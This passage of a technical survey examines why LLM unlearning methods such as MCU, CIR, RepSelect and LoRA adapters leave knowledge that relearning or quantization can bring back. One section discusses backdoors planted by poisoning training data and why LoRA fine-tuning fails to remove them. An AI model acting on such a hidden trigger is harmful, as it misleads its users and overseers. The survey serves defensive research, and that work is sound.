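These differences come from very small tests. The cybersecurity test uses a fifth of a 203-question set, or about 41 questions, so raising the probability on one question from zero to one would raise the average by 2.4 points. The biology test has about 29 questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose K partly to get low accuracy after relearning, which probably makes MCU look slightly better than it is. The biology results are erratic. Raising K from 2 to 4 lowered the score after relearning from 36.7 to 24.3, and a version that did not treat the mean separately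 reached 35.4, worse than CIR without MCU.

The best evidence that direction matters comes from a control that removes the same number of directions from the loss but chooses different ones. With MLP Breaking and CIR on cybersecurity, removing the top 32 principal components gave 31.6 after relearning. Removing the next 32 gave 36.9, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6, about the same as removing none. The biology results followed the same order, at 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7. The number of directions removed therefore cannot alone explain the benefit of removing the top 32.

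The runs in this control started from different levels of forgetting, so Xiao and colleagues also compared CIR with and without MCU at nearly the same accuracy after unlearning. On cybersecurity, relearning raised the score from 23.6 to 38.9 without MCU and from 23.9 to 32.6 with it. However, the run with MCU took 208 steps to reach that level of forgetting, compared with 96 for the run without it. Its weights may have moved further, so the size of the update could explain part of the difference. Results were similar on two other models. The score after relearning was 24.3 with MCU and 30.3 without it on Gemma2-9B, and 36.4 with MCU and 41.7 without it on Qwen3-8B.

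The results for CIR do not fit the theory of dominant components well. Xiao and colleagues found that most of the change in activations with CIR was along the dominant components, which still had the highest recovery ratios. Yet much less of the knowledge returned than with MLP Breaking alone. The direction of the activation changes therefore cannot fully explain how well forgetting lasts. One possible reason is that CIR filters the weight change, and a weight change along weak directions can still move the dominant components of later activations.

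### Damping the strongest gradient directions

Sondej and colleagues look for the cause in the weight updates. They measured how much of the change from existing unlearning methods lies along the strongest activation components. They also fine-tuned the original model on the forget set to see what an attacker's update would look like. The top 50 components held 34 per cent of the part of this update that lay in the components they analysed, close to the 33 to 41 per cent for existing methods. The share for their own method, RepSelect, was about 6 per cent. If they analysed 400 components here, as they did on smaller models, an even spread would put 12.5 per cent in the top 50.

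RepSelect makes a single update to the MLP matrices:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, to bring out behaviour that the model might not otherwise show.
2. With the adapter active, add up the gradient of the forget loss over the whole forget set.
3. Find the 512 strongest singular directions of each matrix's gradient.
4. Damp those directions, update the original weights once, and discard the adapter.

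The damping works on both sides of the gradient. On the input side, an activation a becomes

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i)(a · v_i) v_i

where the sum runs over the 512 directions, λ_i is the singular value of direction v_i, and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. The part of a along v_i is thus multiplied by λ_min/λ_i. Damping the output side in the same way multiplies it by λ_min/λ_i again, so the singular value λ_i becomes λ_min²/λ_i. The strongest direction ends up as the weakest of the 512.

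For example, if a gradient has singular values 8, 4, 1 and 1, damping all four directions on one side makes every value 1, much as the Muon optimizer would. Damping them on both sides gives 1/8, 1/4, 1 and 1, which leaves the exact rank at 4 but raises the stable rank from 1.3 to 2.1. RepSelect therefore works by changing which directions are strong, not by lowering the rank of the update.

Sondej and colleagues compared methods at equal damage to the model's ordinary predictions by training each one only until the model's output probabilities on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original's by a fixed amount. Their main score is the average probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it can't be compared with the multiple-choice scores above. For biology on Llama-3.1-8B, the original model scored 16.0 per cent, or 16.8 after the fine-tuning used as the relearning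 test. With NPO, the model scored 13.7 per cent after unlearning and 14.8 after relearning. With RepSelect, it scored 2.0 per cent after unlearning and 3.8 after relearning.

RepSelect's score nearly doubled during relearning, but it regained only 1.8 of the 14 points it had lost. NPO had lost only 2.3 points and regained about half of them. Its high score after relearning is therefore mainly due to how little it forgot under this limit on damage. Even when Sondej and colleagues raised the limit thirtyfold, none of the existing methods scored below 11 per cent after relearning. RepSelect fell to 0.5 per cent at that setting, but its general knowledge score also dropped from 0.71 to 0.49.

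The benefit was much smaller for some harmful tendencies. On a set of abusive answers about animals, RepSelect left the per-token probability after relearning only about 13 per cent lower than without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds across tokens, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But a model can give the same harmful advice in many different words, and we can infer little about the probability of those other versions from that of one exact answer. When Sondej and colleagues let the model answer the biology questions freely, the overlap with the correct answers after relearning was 16.9 per cent for RepSelect, 25.2 for NPO and 28.3 for the original model.

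### Why damping might help

Sondej and colleagues offer a proof that RepSelect's changes are hard to reverse. Suppose an attacker's update is a multiple of the forget gradient, and unlearning has avoided the k strongest singular directions of that gradient altogether. The share of the attacker's update that overlaps with the directions available to unlearning is then

ε_k = (σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

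where the σ_i are the gradient's singular values. For the values 8, 4, 1 and 1 with k = 2, the overlap is 2/82, or about 2.4 per cent. The proof describes what happens to the old weight change, not to the model's answers. Fine-tuning could leave the change in place and still restore the knowledge through the other directions. Whether it does so is an empirical question, which the relearning tests address more directly.

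Attacks that concentrate on the weak directions that RepSelect changes recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On biology, the score reached 2.3 to 2.7 per cent after these attacks, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. This fits the idea that weak directions contain details of individual facts, which an attacker cannot work out from other facts.

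It is less clear that the weak directions are "forget-specific", the term Sondej and colleagues use for them. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest components of the forget-set activations accounted for 19.3 per cent of the variance on forget text and 4.5 per cent on retain text, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the shares were 5.0 and 3.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.4, so by this measure the strong directions are more specific to the forget set. The weak ones matter less to retain text in absolute terms, because each accounts for about 0.04 per cent of its variance, compared with 0.45 per cent for each of the top ten.

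These figures suggest a simpler explanation, that changing weak directions does less damage to everything else. Results from the preferred version of RepSelect also suggest this. That version uses the retain-set gradient to find the directions to damp, and damps them more strongly. In most of the tests, it did as well as or better than a version based on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues matched the methods by damage, not by the size of the weight change, so a method that did less damage could make a larger change before reaching the limit. The benefit of changing weak directions may therefore come partly from being able to change them more.

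In another experiment, they restricted the update to one band of gradient directions at a time. Bands of weaker directions generally produced more forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it. For abusive answers with Qwen3.5-9B, the stronger bands produced more forgetting at first, but relearning reversed more of it, so a test straight after unlearning would have favoured the less durable update.

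### Discarding the weak directions

In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. They keep the strongest 70 per cent of the singular directions in each combined forget and retain gradient and discard the rest, because forgetting and retention tend to conflict in the weak directions.

If G_f is the forget gradient and G_r the retain gradient, the singular value of the combined gradient along an input direction v is

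σ = ‖G_f v + G_r v‖

Suppose G_f v has length 5, and G_r v has length 4.5 and points exactly the opposite way. Their sum has length 0.5, so the direction v looks weak even though both losses depend strongly on it. A small step along v improves forgetting but damages retention almost as much. Discarding v avoids that damage and gives up little progress on the combined loss.

Forgetting and retention can sometimes both improve even when G_f v and G_r v nearly cancel. Bai and colleagues measure conflict by the cosine of the angle between these vectors, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their proof of a trade-off applies only when this cosine is below −m/M, where m is the length of the shorter vector and M that of the longer. If both vectors have length 5, the cosine would have to be below −1, which is impossible. If their cosine is −0.98, their sum has length 1, and a small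 enough step along this direction slightly improves both forgetting and retention. A small singular value is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of a trade-off.

The filter from Bai and colleagues gives a small average gain on TOFU, most of it from the smallest forget set. They added the filter to the strongest existing methods on TOFU and averaged scores for forgetting and usefulness. When Llama2-7B was made to forget 1 per cent of the authors, the average rose from 0.820 to 0.854 for one method and from 0.760 to 0.786 for another. These two cases account for nearly four-fifths of the total gain over six comparisons. At 5 per cent, the first method's average fell from 0.839 to 0.834 because usefulness dropped more than forgetting improved.

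How many directions are discarded also matters. On the image classification task, Bai and colleagues found that keeping 70 per cent of the directions cut the average gap to a retrained model from 1.21 to 1.10, but the gap was 1.23 when they kept 50 per cent and 1.86 when they kept 10 per cent. Keeping only the strongest tenth therefore made unlearning worse, although that tenth would contain most of the energy in a concentrated gradient. All these scores describe the model straight after unlearning, so they don't show whether the filter makes forgetting more or less resistant to relearning.

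### Why the methods need not contradict each other

The four methods give different meanings to "strong" and "weak", because each decomposes a different object.

| Method | What it decomposes | What it removes or weakens | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCU | Forget-set activations | The mean and strongest components, in the loss | Resist relearning |
| CIR | Activations and output gradients | The strongest components, in the gradient | Resist relearning with little damage |
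| RepSelect | Forget-set weight gradient | The 512 strongest directions | Resist relearning with little damage |
| Spectral Saliency | Combined forget and retain gradient | The weakest 30 per cent of directions | Balance forgetting and retention |

RepSelect and Spectral Saliency may remove the same direction. For simplicity, suppose the forget gradient and the combined gradient have the same singular directions, and a singular value of 5 counts as strong and 0.5 as weak. A minus sign means the retain gradient points opposite to the forget gradient.

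| Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Combined | RepSelect | Spectral Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | Damps | Discards |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Damps | Keeps |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Keeps | Discards |

The first row fits a direction that forget and retain text share. RepSelect has no retain loss in its update, so the forget and retain signals never cancel and the direction still looks strong. In Spectral Saliency the signals do cancel and the direction looks weak, but both methods suppress it.

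The methods disagree about the other two rows. A direction that matters strongly for forgetting and not at all for retention is ideal for Spectral Saliency, but RepSelect damps it because an attacker's gradient would probably be strong there too. A weak direction with no retain signal is worth keeping if the forgetting must survive relearning, but it adds little to a score measured right after unlearning. The better choice depends on whether anyone will be able to fine-tune the model.

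None of the four methods decomposes the finished weight delta ΔW. RepSelect takes one plain gradient step, so its ΔW is a multiple of the damped gradient. For methods that take many steps, a strong direction of ΔW need not be a strong direction of any single gradient or a dominant component of the activations.

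## Whether forgetting confined to adapters is shallower

If the directions of a weight change affect how long forgetting lasts, the number of directions may matter too. The argument that adapters forget less deeply than full fine-tuning has four steps:

1. A model stores a body of knowledge along many directions in its weight matrices.
2. An adapter of rank r changes at most r directions in each matrix.
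3. Whatever the model stores along the other directions survives.
4. Further training can use what survives to bring back the rest.

If the argument is right, unlearning by full fine-tuning should withstand relearning better than unlearning through an adapter, and a rank-64 adapter should do better than a rank-8 one. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that unlearns a model both ways, relearns both versions and compares how much knowledge returns. The available evidence is indirect, and in most of it the size of the weight change may vary along with its rank.

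### When the number of directions matters

A simple linear model of memory shows where the argument holds. Suppose a matrix stores n facts as

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ

Each k_i is an input vector of length one that represents a question, and each v_i is an output vector that represents the answer. If the k_i are perpendicular, the input k_i produces exactly v_i. Adding the rank-1 matrix −v₁k₁ᵀ then deletes the first fact completely. If the answer vectors are linearly independent, deleting 40 facts requires a change of rank 40, so a rank-16 adapter on this matrix cannot delete them all.

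Such an adapter may still be able to block all 40 answers. Let u be an output direction of length one that later layers need in order to produce any of them. The change

ΔW = −uuᵀW

has rank 1 and removes everything that the matrix outputs along u. The model stops answering, but the other parts of each v_i remain, and so does everything that earlier layers compute. This kind of forgetting would probably fail a relearning test quickly, because training has to restore only one direction.

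The argument is therefore strongest when the forget set contains many independent facts, the rank is low and few matrices have adapters. But developers often adapt many matrices. Llama-2-7B has seven linear matrices in each of its 32 layers, so rank-16 adapters on all of them can change up to 3,584 directions in total. That is a fairly large number, although the directions are not interchangeable, because a change in one layer cannot delete what another layer stores.

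A high rank does not guarantee depth either. Multiplying a late matrix by 0.01 is a full-rank change, yet it leaves the earlier layers intact. Adding random noise of about 10⁻⁷ to every weight is also a full-rank change, affecting all 4,096 directions of a matrix, but it is so small that the model's answers would almost certainly stay the same.

Knowledge that survives in the weights may also be hard to recover. MCU and RepSelect rely on evidence that relearning reverses changes along strong directions faster than changes along weak ones. A low-rank change along weak directions might therefore withstand relearning longer than a high-rank change along strong ones.

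Limiting the rank of an update does not limit its size, as the runaway growth in Garg and colleagues' rank-4 runs showed, though some developers regard the rank limit as a safeguard. *BLADE* (2026), an unlearning method that puts adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, relies on the low-rank bottleneck to prevent catastrophic weight drift under aggressive forgetting gradients.

Forgetting can also be shallow for a reason unrelated to rank, since a model may still infer a lost fact from related ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) chooses which facts to unlearn so as to block these inferences. With LoRA, this choice raised the unlearning score of gradient ascent from 0.109 to 0.789, though it somewhat weakened nearby knowledge and reasoning. The low score was therefore due largely to the choice of facts rather than to the use of adapters.

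### Activation changes at ranks 8 to 64

Xiao and colleagues come closest to comparing adapters with full fine-tuning under relearning. They repeated their activation analysis of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA adapters at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, using gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking. With every loss and at every rank, most of the change was in the dominant components, which also had the highest recovery ratios, as with full fine-tuning. They conclude that the weakness comes from the geometry of the model's activations rather than the training method.

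This is evidence against one version of the argument, that low rank causes the change to concentrate in easily reversed components. If it did, the pattern should have faded at higher ranks and been weakest with full fine-tuning.

The rerun measured activations, not accuracy after relearning, so it does not show that adapters and full fine-tuning forget equally deeply. Both of its measures are also ratios, which do not reflect the size of the change. Suppose full fine-tuning moves an activation by 6 along a dominant component and 0.1 along a minor one, while an adapter moves it by 0.6 and 0.01. The dominant component accounts for 98 per cent of the change in both cases. If relearning reverses nine-tenths of each movement, the recovery ratios are also the same, even though full fine-tuning moved the activation ten times as far.

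The activation pattern was much the same with and without the CIR gradient filter, but relearning restored much less knowledge when the filter was used. Adapters and full fine-tuning could likewise differ in how much knowledge relearning restores, without the difference appearing in the activation ratios.

With the most common losses, adapters also have little room to do worse than full fine-tuning, because relearning already reverses nearly all the forgetting it produces. Full fine-tuning with gradient ascent lowered the cybersecurity score from 57.6 per cent to 25.1, and relearning raised it to 57.0. With NPO, the score fell to 23.9 and recovered to 57.1. On biology, the relearned models scored 69.0 and 66.7, above the original model's 64.0, perhaps because relearning also taught them the form of the task. A comparison with adapters would be more informative with a loss for which some forgetting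 survives relearning after full fine-tuning.

### Whether forgetting survives quantization

Adapters might do better under a different test, 4-bit quantization, which rounds weights to a coarse grid. Abitante and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning changes each weight too little for the change to survive this rounding. If the grid points are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.022 rounds to 0.02, and it still does after unlearning has raised it by 0.0001. They argue that when most weights round to the same values as before, the quantized model reverts to its state before unlearning.

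Rounding preserves small changes somewhat better than this suggests. Let s be the distance between grid points and δ the change to a weight. If the original weights lie evenly between grid points, a share |δ|/s of them cross a rounding boundary, and each moves by a full step s. The average change is still δ, but each weight's change has random noise of about √(s|δ|). In the example, 1 per cent of the weights move, and the noise is about 0.001, ten times δ.

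Whether the change stands out from this noise depends on its rank. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the noise has a largest singular value of about 0.13. A rank-1 change whose entries are all 0.0001 has a singular value of 0.41, well above the noise. A change with entries of the same size but random signs has no singular value above about 0.013, well below it. This calculation assumes that the sign of each entry is independent of the weight's position on the grid. If that is roughly true, a low-rank change should survive quantization better than a diffuse change of equal size. The argument from low rank predicts the opposite for relearning.

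Abitante and colleagues tested adapters on Llama-2-7B with the two text collections in MUSE, the Harry Potter books and BBC news. They put adapters on every linear matrix and merged them into the weights before quantization. The forget loss was gradient ascent (GA) or NPO. The retain loss was either ordinary prediction error (GDR) or a penalty on drifting from the original model's output probabilities (KLR). In the table, the verbatim score measures how closely the model continues a forgotten passage as originally written, so lower is better. Utility measures how well the model answers questions about the retain set. Each cell shows the score before and after 4-bit quantization.

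| Model | Books, verbatim | Books, utility | News, verbatim | News, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.70 → 94.78 | 69.56 → 51.05 | 56.85 → 46.35 | 55.21 → 49.70 |
| GA + GDR, full | 0.00 → 0.00 | 68.74 → 53.79 | 52.15 → 42.07 | 49.57 → 40.06 |
| GA + GDR, LoRA | 0.00 → 0.00 | 61.90 → 53.16 | 46.49 → 40.22 | 47.78 → 44.82 |
| GA + KLR, full | 0.00 → 0.00 | 62.14 → 44.13 | 49.01 → 43.38 | 52.14 → 44.18 |
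| GA + KLR, LoRA | 0.00 → 0.14 | 62.19 → 50.30 | 52.33 → 41.72 | 52.29 → 47.77 |
| NPO + GDR, full | 54.61 → 41.18 | 60.09 → 50.17 | 26.89 → 23.91 | 48.90 → 44.01 |
| NPO + GDR, LoRA | 22.67 → 20.30 | 59.65 → 58.10 | 46.39 → 37.78 | 48.61 → 46.40 |
| NPO + KLR, full | 51.39 → 38.65 | 60.25 → 48.50 | 24.03 → 22.09 | 48.13 → 44.76 |
| NPO + KLR, LoRA | 16.76 → 17.03 | 41.82 → 42.02 | 35.67 → 28.24 | 40.89 → 39.96 |

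Quantization reduced utility less with LoRA adapters than with full fine-tuning in all eight comparisons. The clearest case is NPO with GDR on the books, where 4-bit utility was 58.10 with LoRA and 50.17 with full fine-tuning. However, the adapter version started with lower utility in several cases, and after quantization its utility was higher in only five of the eight.

Higher utility after quantization does not imply more durable forgetting. With full fine-tuning, quantization never raised the verbatim score, and it raised a separate score for facts about the forgotten text in only one of the eight settings, from 45.81 to 46.80. The damage from quantization was therefore mostly to utility, which also fell in the original model, from 69.56 to 51.05 on the books.

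Quantization makes every model worse, so an unlearned model's score could fall even if some forgotten knowledge returned. A better check is to compare the quantized unlearned model with the quantized original. After gradient ascent on the books, the verbatim score was zero, against 94.78 for the quantized original, so the forgetting survived. For NPO with GDR on the news articles, quantization narrowed the gap between the original and the unlearned model from 30 points to 22, so at most part of the forgetting was lost. Abitante and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization brought forgotten knowledge back, but their own baselines do not reproduce that failure.

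Another reported benefit of LoRA, a better privacy score, was present before quantization, so it did not come from resistance to rounding. MUSE's privacy score measures how easily an outsider can tell that the model was trained on the forget set, and its ideal value is zero. For gradient ascent with KLR on the books, full fine-tuning scored −24.66 at full precision and −25.68 at 4 bits, while LoRA scored −3.67 and −5.86.

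On news, NPO adapters forgot much less than fully fine-tuned models, even before quantization. With GDR, the verbatim score was 46.39 with LoRA and 26.89 with full fine-tuning, compared with 56.85 for the original model. On books, the adapter forgot more, scoring 22.67 against 54.61 for full fine-tuning. These different starting points make the changes under quantization hard to compare.

The study cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of update size either. The adapters used learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴, at least ten times the usual rates for full fine-tuning. The rates are not directly comparable, because an adapter's rate applies to A and B and not to their product. Abitante and colleagues expect the higher rates to produce larger weight changes, but they did not measure the changes. They also searched 48 combinations of rank, scale, learning rate and training length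 for the adapters, but the results do not show how forgetting varied with rank.

### Backdoors that adapters fail to remove

Research on backdoors offers a different explanation for shallow forgetting through adapters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, which an attacker can plant by poisoning a model's training data. Defenders often try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on clean data, but LoRA does this badly. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, attribute this to the adapter's singular values, which are far smaller than those of the pretrained weights, and to its directions, which match the clean task poorly and overlap with those that respond to the trigger. They reject the common view that low rank is the main cause.

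Suppose the original matrix turns the trigger's activation into an output of length 5, and the adapter adds an output of length 0.5 in exactly the opposite direction. The trigger signal falls by only 10 per cent. Adding input directions perpendicular to the trigger would raise the adapter's rank without changing this signal, but making the existing adapter ten times larger would cancel it. Luong and Chen derive a threshold of this kind, above which an adapter can in theory suppress the trigger, and report that standard LoRA rarely reaches it.

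The proposed remedy, RoRA, adds training penalties to improve the adapter's directions and rescales its singular values after training. Across several language benchmarks and types of attack, it substantially reduced the attacks' success rate while maintaining accuracy on clean inputs. This suggests that an adapter can forget far better while remaining low-rank, but because RoRA changes both size and direction, the overall result does not show how much each contributed.

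The findings about direction may not carry over to unlearning. Clean data contains no examples of the trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning puts little pressure on the directions that respond to it. Unlearning, by contrast, trains on the forget set and directly penalizes the unwanted answers. The point about size applies more generally, since a change in the right direction can still be too small. The tests also differ, because attack success measures what a model does immediately after the repair, while a relearning test measures what further training can bring back.

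### An optimizer that spreads each step

If changing few directions made forgetting shallow, an optimizer that spreads each step more evenly might make it deeper. Choi and colleagues report results that seem to fit. Their spectral unlearning updates each weight matrix as a whole, not entry by entry as AdamW does. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, the ideal spectral step is

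−η · UVᵀ

which gives every singular direction of the gradient the same strength. Computing this exactly is too expensive for a large model, so they use three optimizers that approximate it: Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP.

The relearning test compared SOAP with AdamW for NPO, RMU and gradient difference. Models unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU and were then retrained on a random tenth of the forget set, while the test tracked how easily they could complete the forgotten answers word for word. Models unlearned with SOAP ended with less recovery for all three losses. For RMU, the rebound was sharper with AdamW. NPO with SOAP stayed close to a model that had never trained on the forget set.

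The main experiments measure how well each optimizer captures correlations in the gradient, how far the weights move in each block and how far the activations drift. They do not measure the rank of the weight delta or include a LoRA adapter. The ideal step has a flat spectrum, but SOAP only approximates that step, and the sum of many steps need not have a flat spectrum. AdamW can also produce steps of full exact rank. The experiments therefore compare two kinds of unrestricted update and provide little evidence about what happens when an adapter caps the rank.

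The size of the updates could explain some of the difference. For RMU, SOAP made larger updates than AdamW in the early and middle blocks, where the forget and retain gradients disagreed most, and moved the forget-set activations further. Choi and colleagues suggest that a larger shift may take more fine-tuning to undo. The models probably also started relearning from different points. In the broader comparison on TOFU, the average extraction strength before relearning was 0.069 for spectral optimizers and 0.090 for the others. TOFU's facts, which the model learned by fine-tuning, may also be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

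### Changes spread over many layers

Depth might depend more on how many layers change than on how many directions change in each. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, argue that small changes to a few layers are easy to reverse, while large changes across many layers cause lasting damage. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and changes E₁ and E₂, the combined change is

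(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) − W₂W₁ = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁

The last term appears only if both layers change, and deeper networks have many more terms of this kind. If each of L layers has a spectral norm of 1 and changes by at most ε, the total change is at most (1 + ε)^L − 1. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 1 per cent when one layer changes and 37 per cent when 32 do.

This bound does not depend on rank. Rank-8 adapters in all 32 layers spread the change widely, while full fine-tuning of three layers, as in Li and colleagues' CUT, concentrates it. If Xu and colleagues are right, the choice of layers could matter more than the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning. But the derivation concerns only the size of a change, and a large change could still be easy to undo if relearning gradients point back towards the original weights.

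Xu and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, varying the learning rate and the number of successive deletion requests. They did not compare a change to a few layers with a change of the same size to many layers. The table gives Yi-6B's accuracy in predicting text from the forget and retain sets, before and after relearning, when gradient ascent handled 100 successive requests. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

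| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |

The model seemed to collapse at the two lower rates but recovered almost completely. At the highest rate, neither set recovered, so the model had broken down generally rather than forgotten selectively. Xu and colleagues distinguish such a collapse from useful irreversible forgetting, which should leave performance on the retain set and unrelated abilities near their original levels. In the Yi-6B runs where forget-set accuracy stayed near zero after relearning, retain-set accuracy had also collapsed.

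Relearning also failed after milder damage. When random labels replaced the true ones, six requests at the highest rate lowered accuracy by 6.2 points to 72.7 on the forget set and by 4.4 points to 61.1 on the retain set, so this forgetting was not very selective either. Relearning changed neither accuracy.

Some of the failure to recover may also come from relearning itself. In the same setting, gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss left forget-set accuracy at 77.0, barely below the original. This accuracy should have risen after relearning, but it fell to 61.6, and retain accuracy fell from 64.0 to 54.4. Failure to recover under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

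The experiments show that the size of the update can decide the outcome when the method and the number of requests stay the same. Increasing the learning rate tenfold turned almost complete recovery into almost none. Comparisons between adapters and full fine-tuning may therefore be misleading if the two use different learning rates.

### What a fair comparison would need

A direct test would use one model, one unlearning loss and one set of independent facts, divided as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test. It would compare unlearning by full fine-tuning with unlearning through adapters at several ranks, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256, on the same matrices. Each version would need its own equally thorough search over learning rates.

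The models must forget equally well before relearning begins. Otherwise, a higher rank could look more durable simply because it removed more in the first place. *LUNE* (2025), which trains adapters on negative examples, varied the rank from 2 to 32 and found that unlearning success rose until about rank 16 and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues also found stronger forgetting as rank rose from 2 to 16 in ablations of their gradient-reconstruction method, though their method applies the final change to the full weights. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of CIR with and without MCU offers a practical way to match models. They saved the model after every pass over the data, ran the relearning test on every saved version, and compared versions that had forgotten equally well.

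The models being compared must also be similarly useful, since a broken model can look like one that has forgotten deeply. This is a particular risk with full fine-tuning on little data. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) unlearned 5 per cent of the data from LLaVA-OneVision, a model that handles images and text. When its baseline, IDK Tuning, used full fine-tuning, scores on the retain set fell to around 0.1 or lower.

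Matching the size of the weight change is harder, because deltas of different rank cannot match on every measure of size. Suppose two deltas both have a Frobenius norm of 1 and equal nonzero singular values. Each singular value is 0.25 at rank 16 and about 0.016 at rank 4,096, so the low-rank delta can stretch an activation 16 times as much. A careful study would match either the Frobenius norm or the largest singular value, report the other, and then repeat the comparison with the other matched. It could also truncate the delta from full fine-tuning to several ranks, scale each version back to the original size, and test relearning on each. This would vary rank without a separate unlearning run for each version.

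Every model should get the same relearning budget, but the form of relearning can still favour one unlearning method over another. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same amount of relearning through adapters on the matrices that unlearning changed. A rank-16 relearning adapter can exactly cancel a rank-16 unlearning update, but it can only approximate the reverse of a full-rank one. This may matter little in practice, because relearning can restore the knowledge without restoring the old weights. The comparison should nevertheless include relearning by full fine-tuning, because testing only with adapters might make forgetting through adapters look shallower than it is.

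The number of relearning steps can also skew comparisons. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which text on the forgotten topic had restored the most knowledge. Its relearning sets differed in size, so one pass over each gave different numbers of training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses relearning sets of several sizes, which can reveal differences that a single size would miss.

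The wording of the relearning text can also change the result. In their TOFU experiments, Yoon and colleagues unlearned the names of invented authors and then retrained on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, and the second contained questions in the same format as the unlearned ones, but about the names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the names, even after many steps, while retraining on the second restored them after a few. If adapters and full fine-tuning differ in how they suppress a question format, a test that uses only one kind of text could rank them wrongly.

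The test also needs enough questions. With 41 questions, about as many as in Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity test, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 questions. Repeating both unlearning and relearning with different random seeds would show how much of the remaining variation comes from training.

If models with equal initial forgetting, usefulness and update size lost less of their forgetting as rank rose, that would directly support the argument from low rank. If the differences disappeared once update sizes matched, size would be the better explanation. Rank might also matter only for large forget sets, as the linear model of memory suggests, so the experiment should also vary the number of facts. With ten facts, even a rank-16 adapter might have more directions than it needs.

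## Removing the change when the original model is available

Someone who holds the original model needs no relearning to bring the knowledge back, because subtraction undoes the unlearning completely:

W_u − ΔW = W₀

Subtracting ΔW works for every method and at every rank, but it is circular because computing ΔW requires W₀, which already contains all of the original model's knowledge. Subtraction only helps someone who has ΔW but not W₀, for example because the developer released a merged model and also published the adapter.

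The two models must also have their weights in the same order. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP block, with matching changes to the matrices on either side, leaves every output the same but makes the difference between the two models' matrices meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan note that this could evade their method, which compares weights, but that the unusually large difference would reveal the reordering.

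Subtracting part of the delta is more informative than subtracting all of it. If removing a few strong directions makes the forgetting disappear, the forgetting depended on those directions. The truncation test does the reverse, keeping the strongest directions and discarding the rest.

### Two removal curves

Removing the k strongest directions of the delta from a matrix leaves

W_u − ΔW_k = W₀ + σ_(k+1) u_(k+1) v_(k+1)ᵀ + … + σ_n u_n v_nᵀ

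If s₀ is the original model's score on the forget set, s_u the unlearned model's and s_k the score after this removal, the share of the lost performance that returns is

R(k) = (s_k − s_u) / (s₀ − s_u)

For example, if the original model scores 60 per cent, the unlearned model 30 and the partly restored model 45, R is 0.5. R is always 0 when none of the delta has been removed and 1 when all of it has, so the useful information is in the shape of the curve between those points.

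The linear model of memory, in which a matrix stores each fact as one outer product, gives two extreme shapes for the delta. In one, the delta blocks a single output direction that all 40 answers need. In the other, it deletes the 40 facts one by one, and their answer vectors are perpendicular and equally strong.

| Directions removed | R, delta that blocks one direction | R, delta that deletes 40 facts |
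|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |

A real curve may jump instead of rising smoothly. Suppose two directions each block all the answers. Removing the stronger one restores no answers, and removing both restores all of them, so the removal test counts two directions. The truncation test would count only one for the same delta, because keeping either direction is enough for complete forgetting. A careful study would report both tests, since removal shows which directions the forgetting depends on and truncation shows which are sufficient for it.

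Removing the strongest directions also shrinks the delta, so a steep curve could result from the smaller size alone. As with truncation, the result needs to be compared with a delta scaled down evenly to the same size.

### Truncating real deltas

No one appears to have published a removal or truncation curve for a delta produced by full fine-tuning with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. Researchers have truncated deltas from other kinds of training, mostly to save storage, and the results vary widely.

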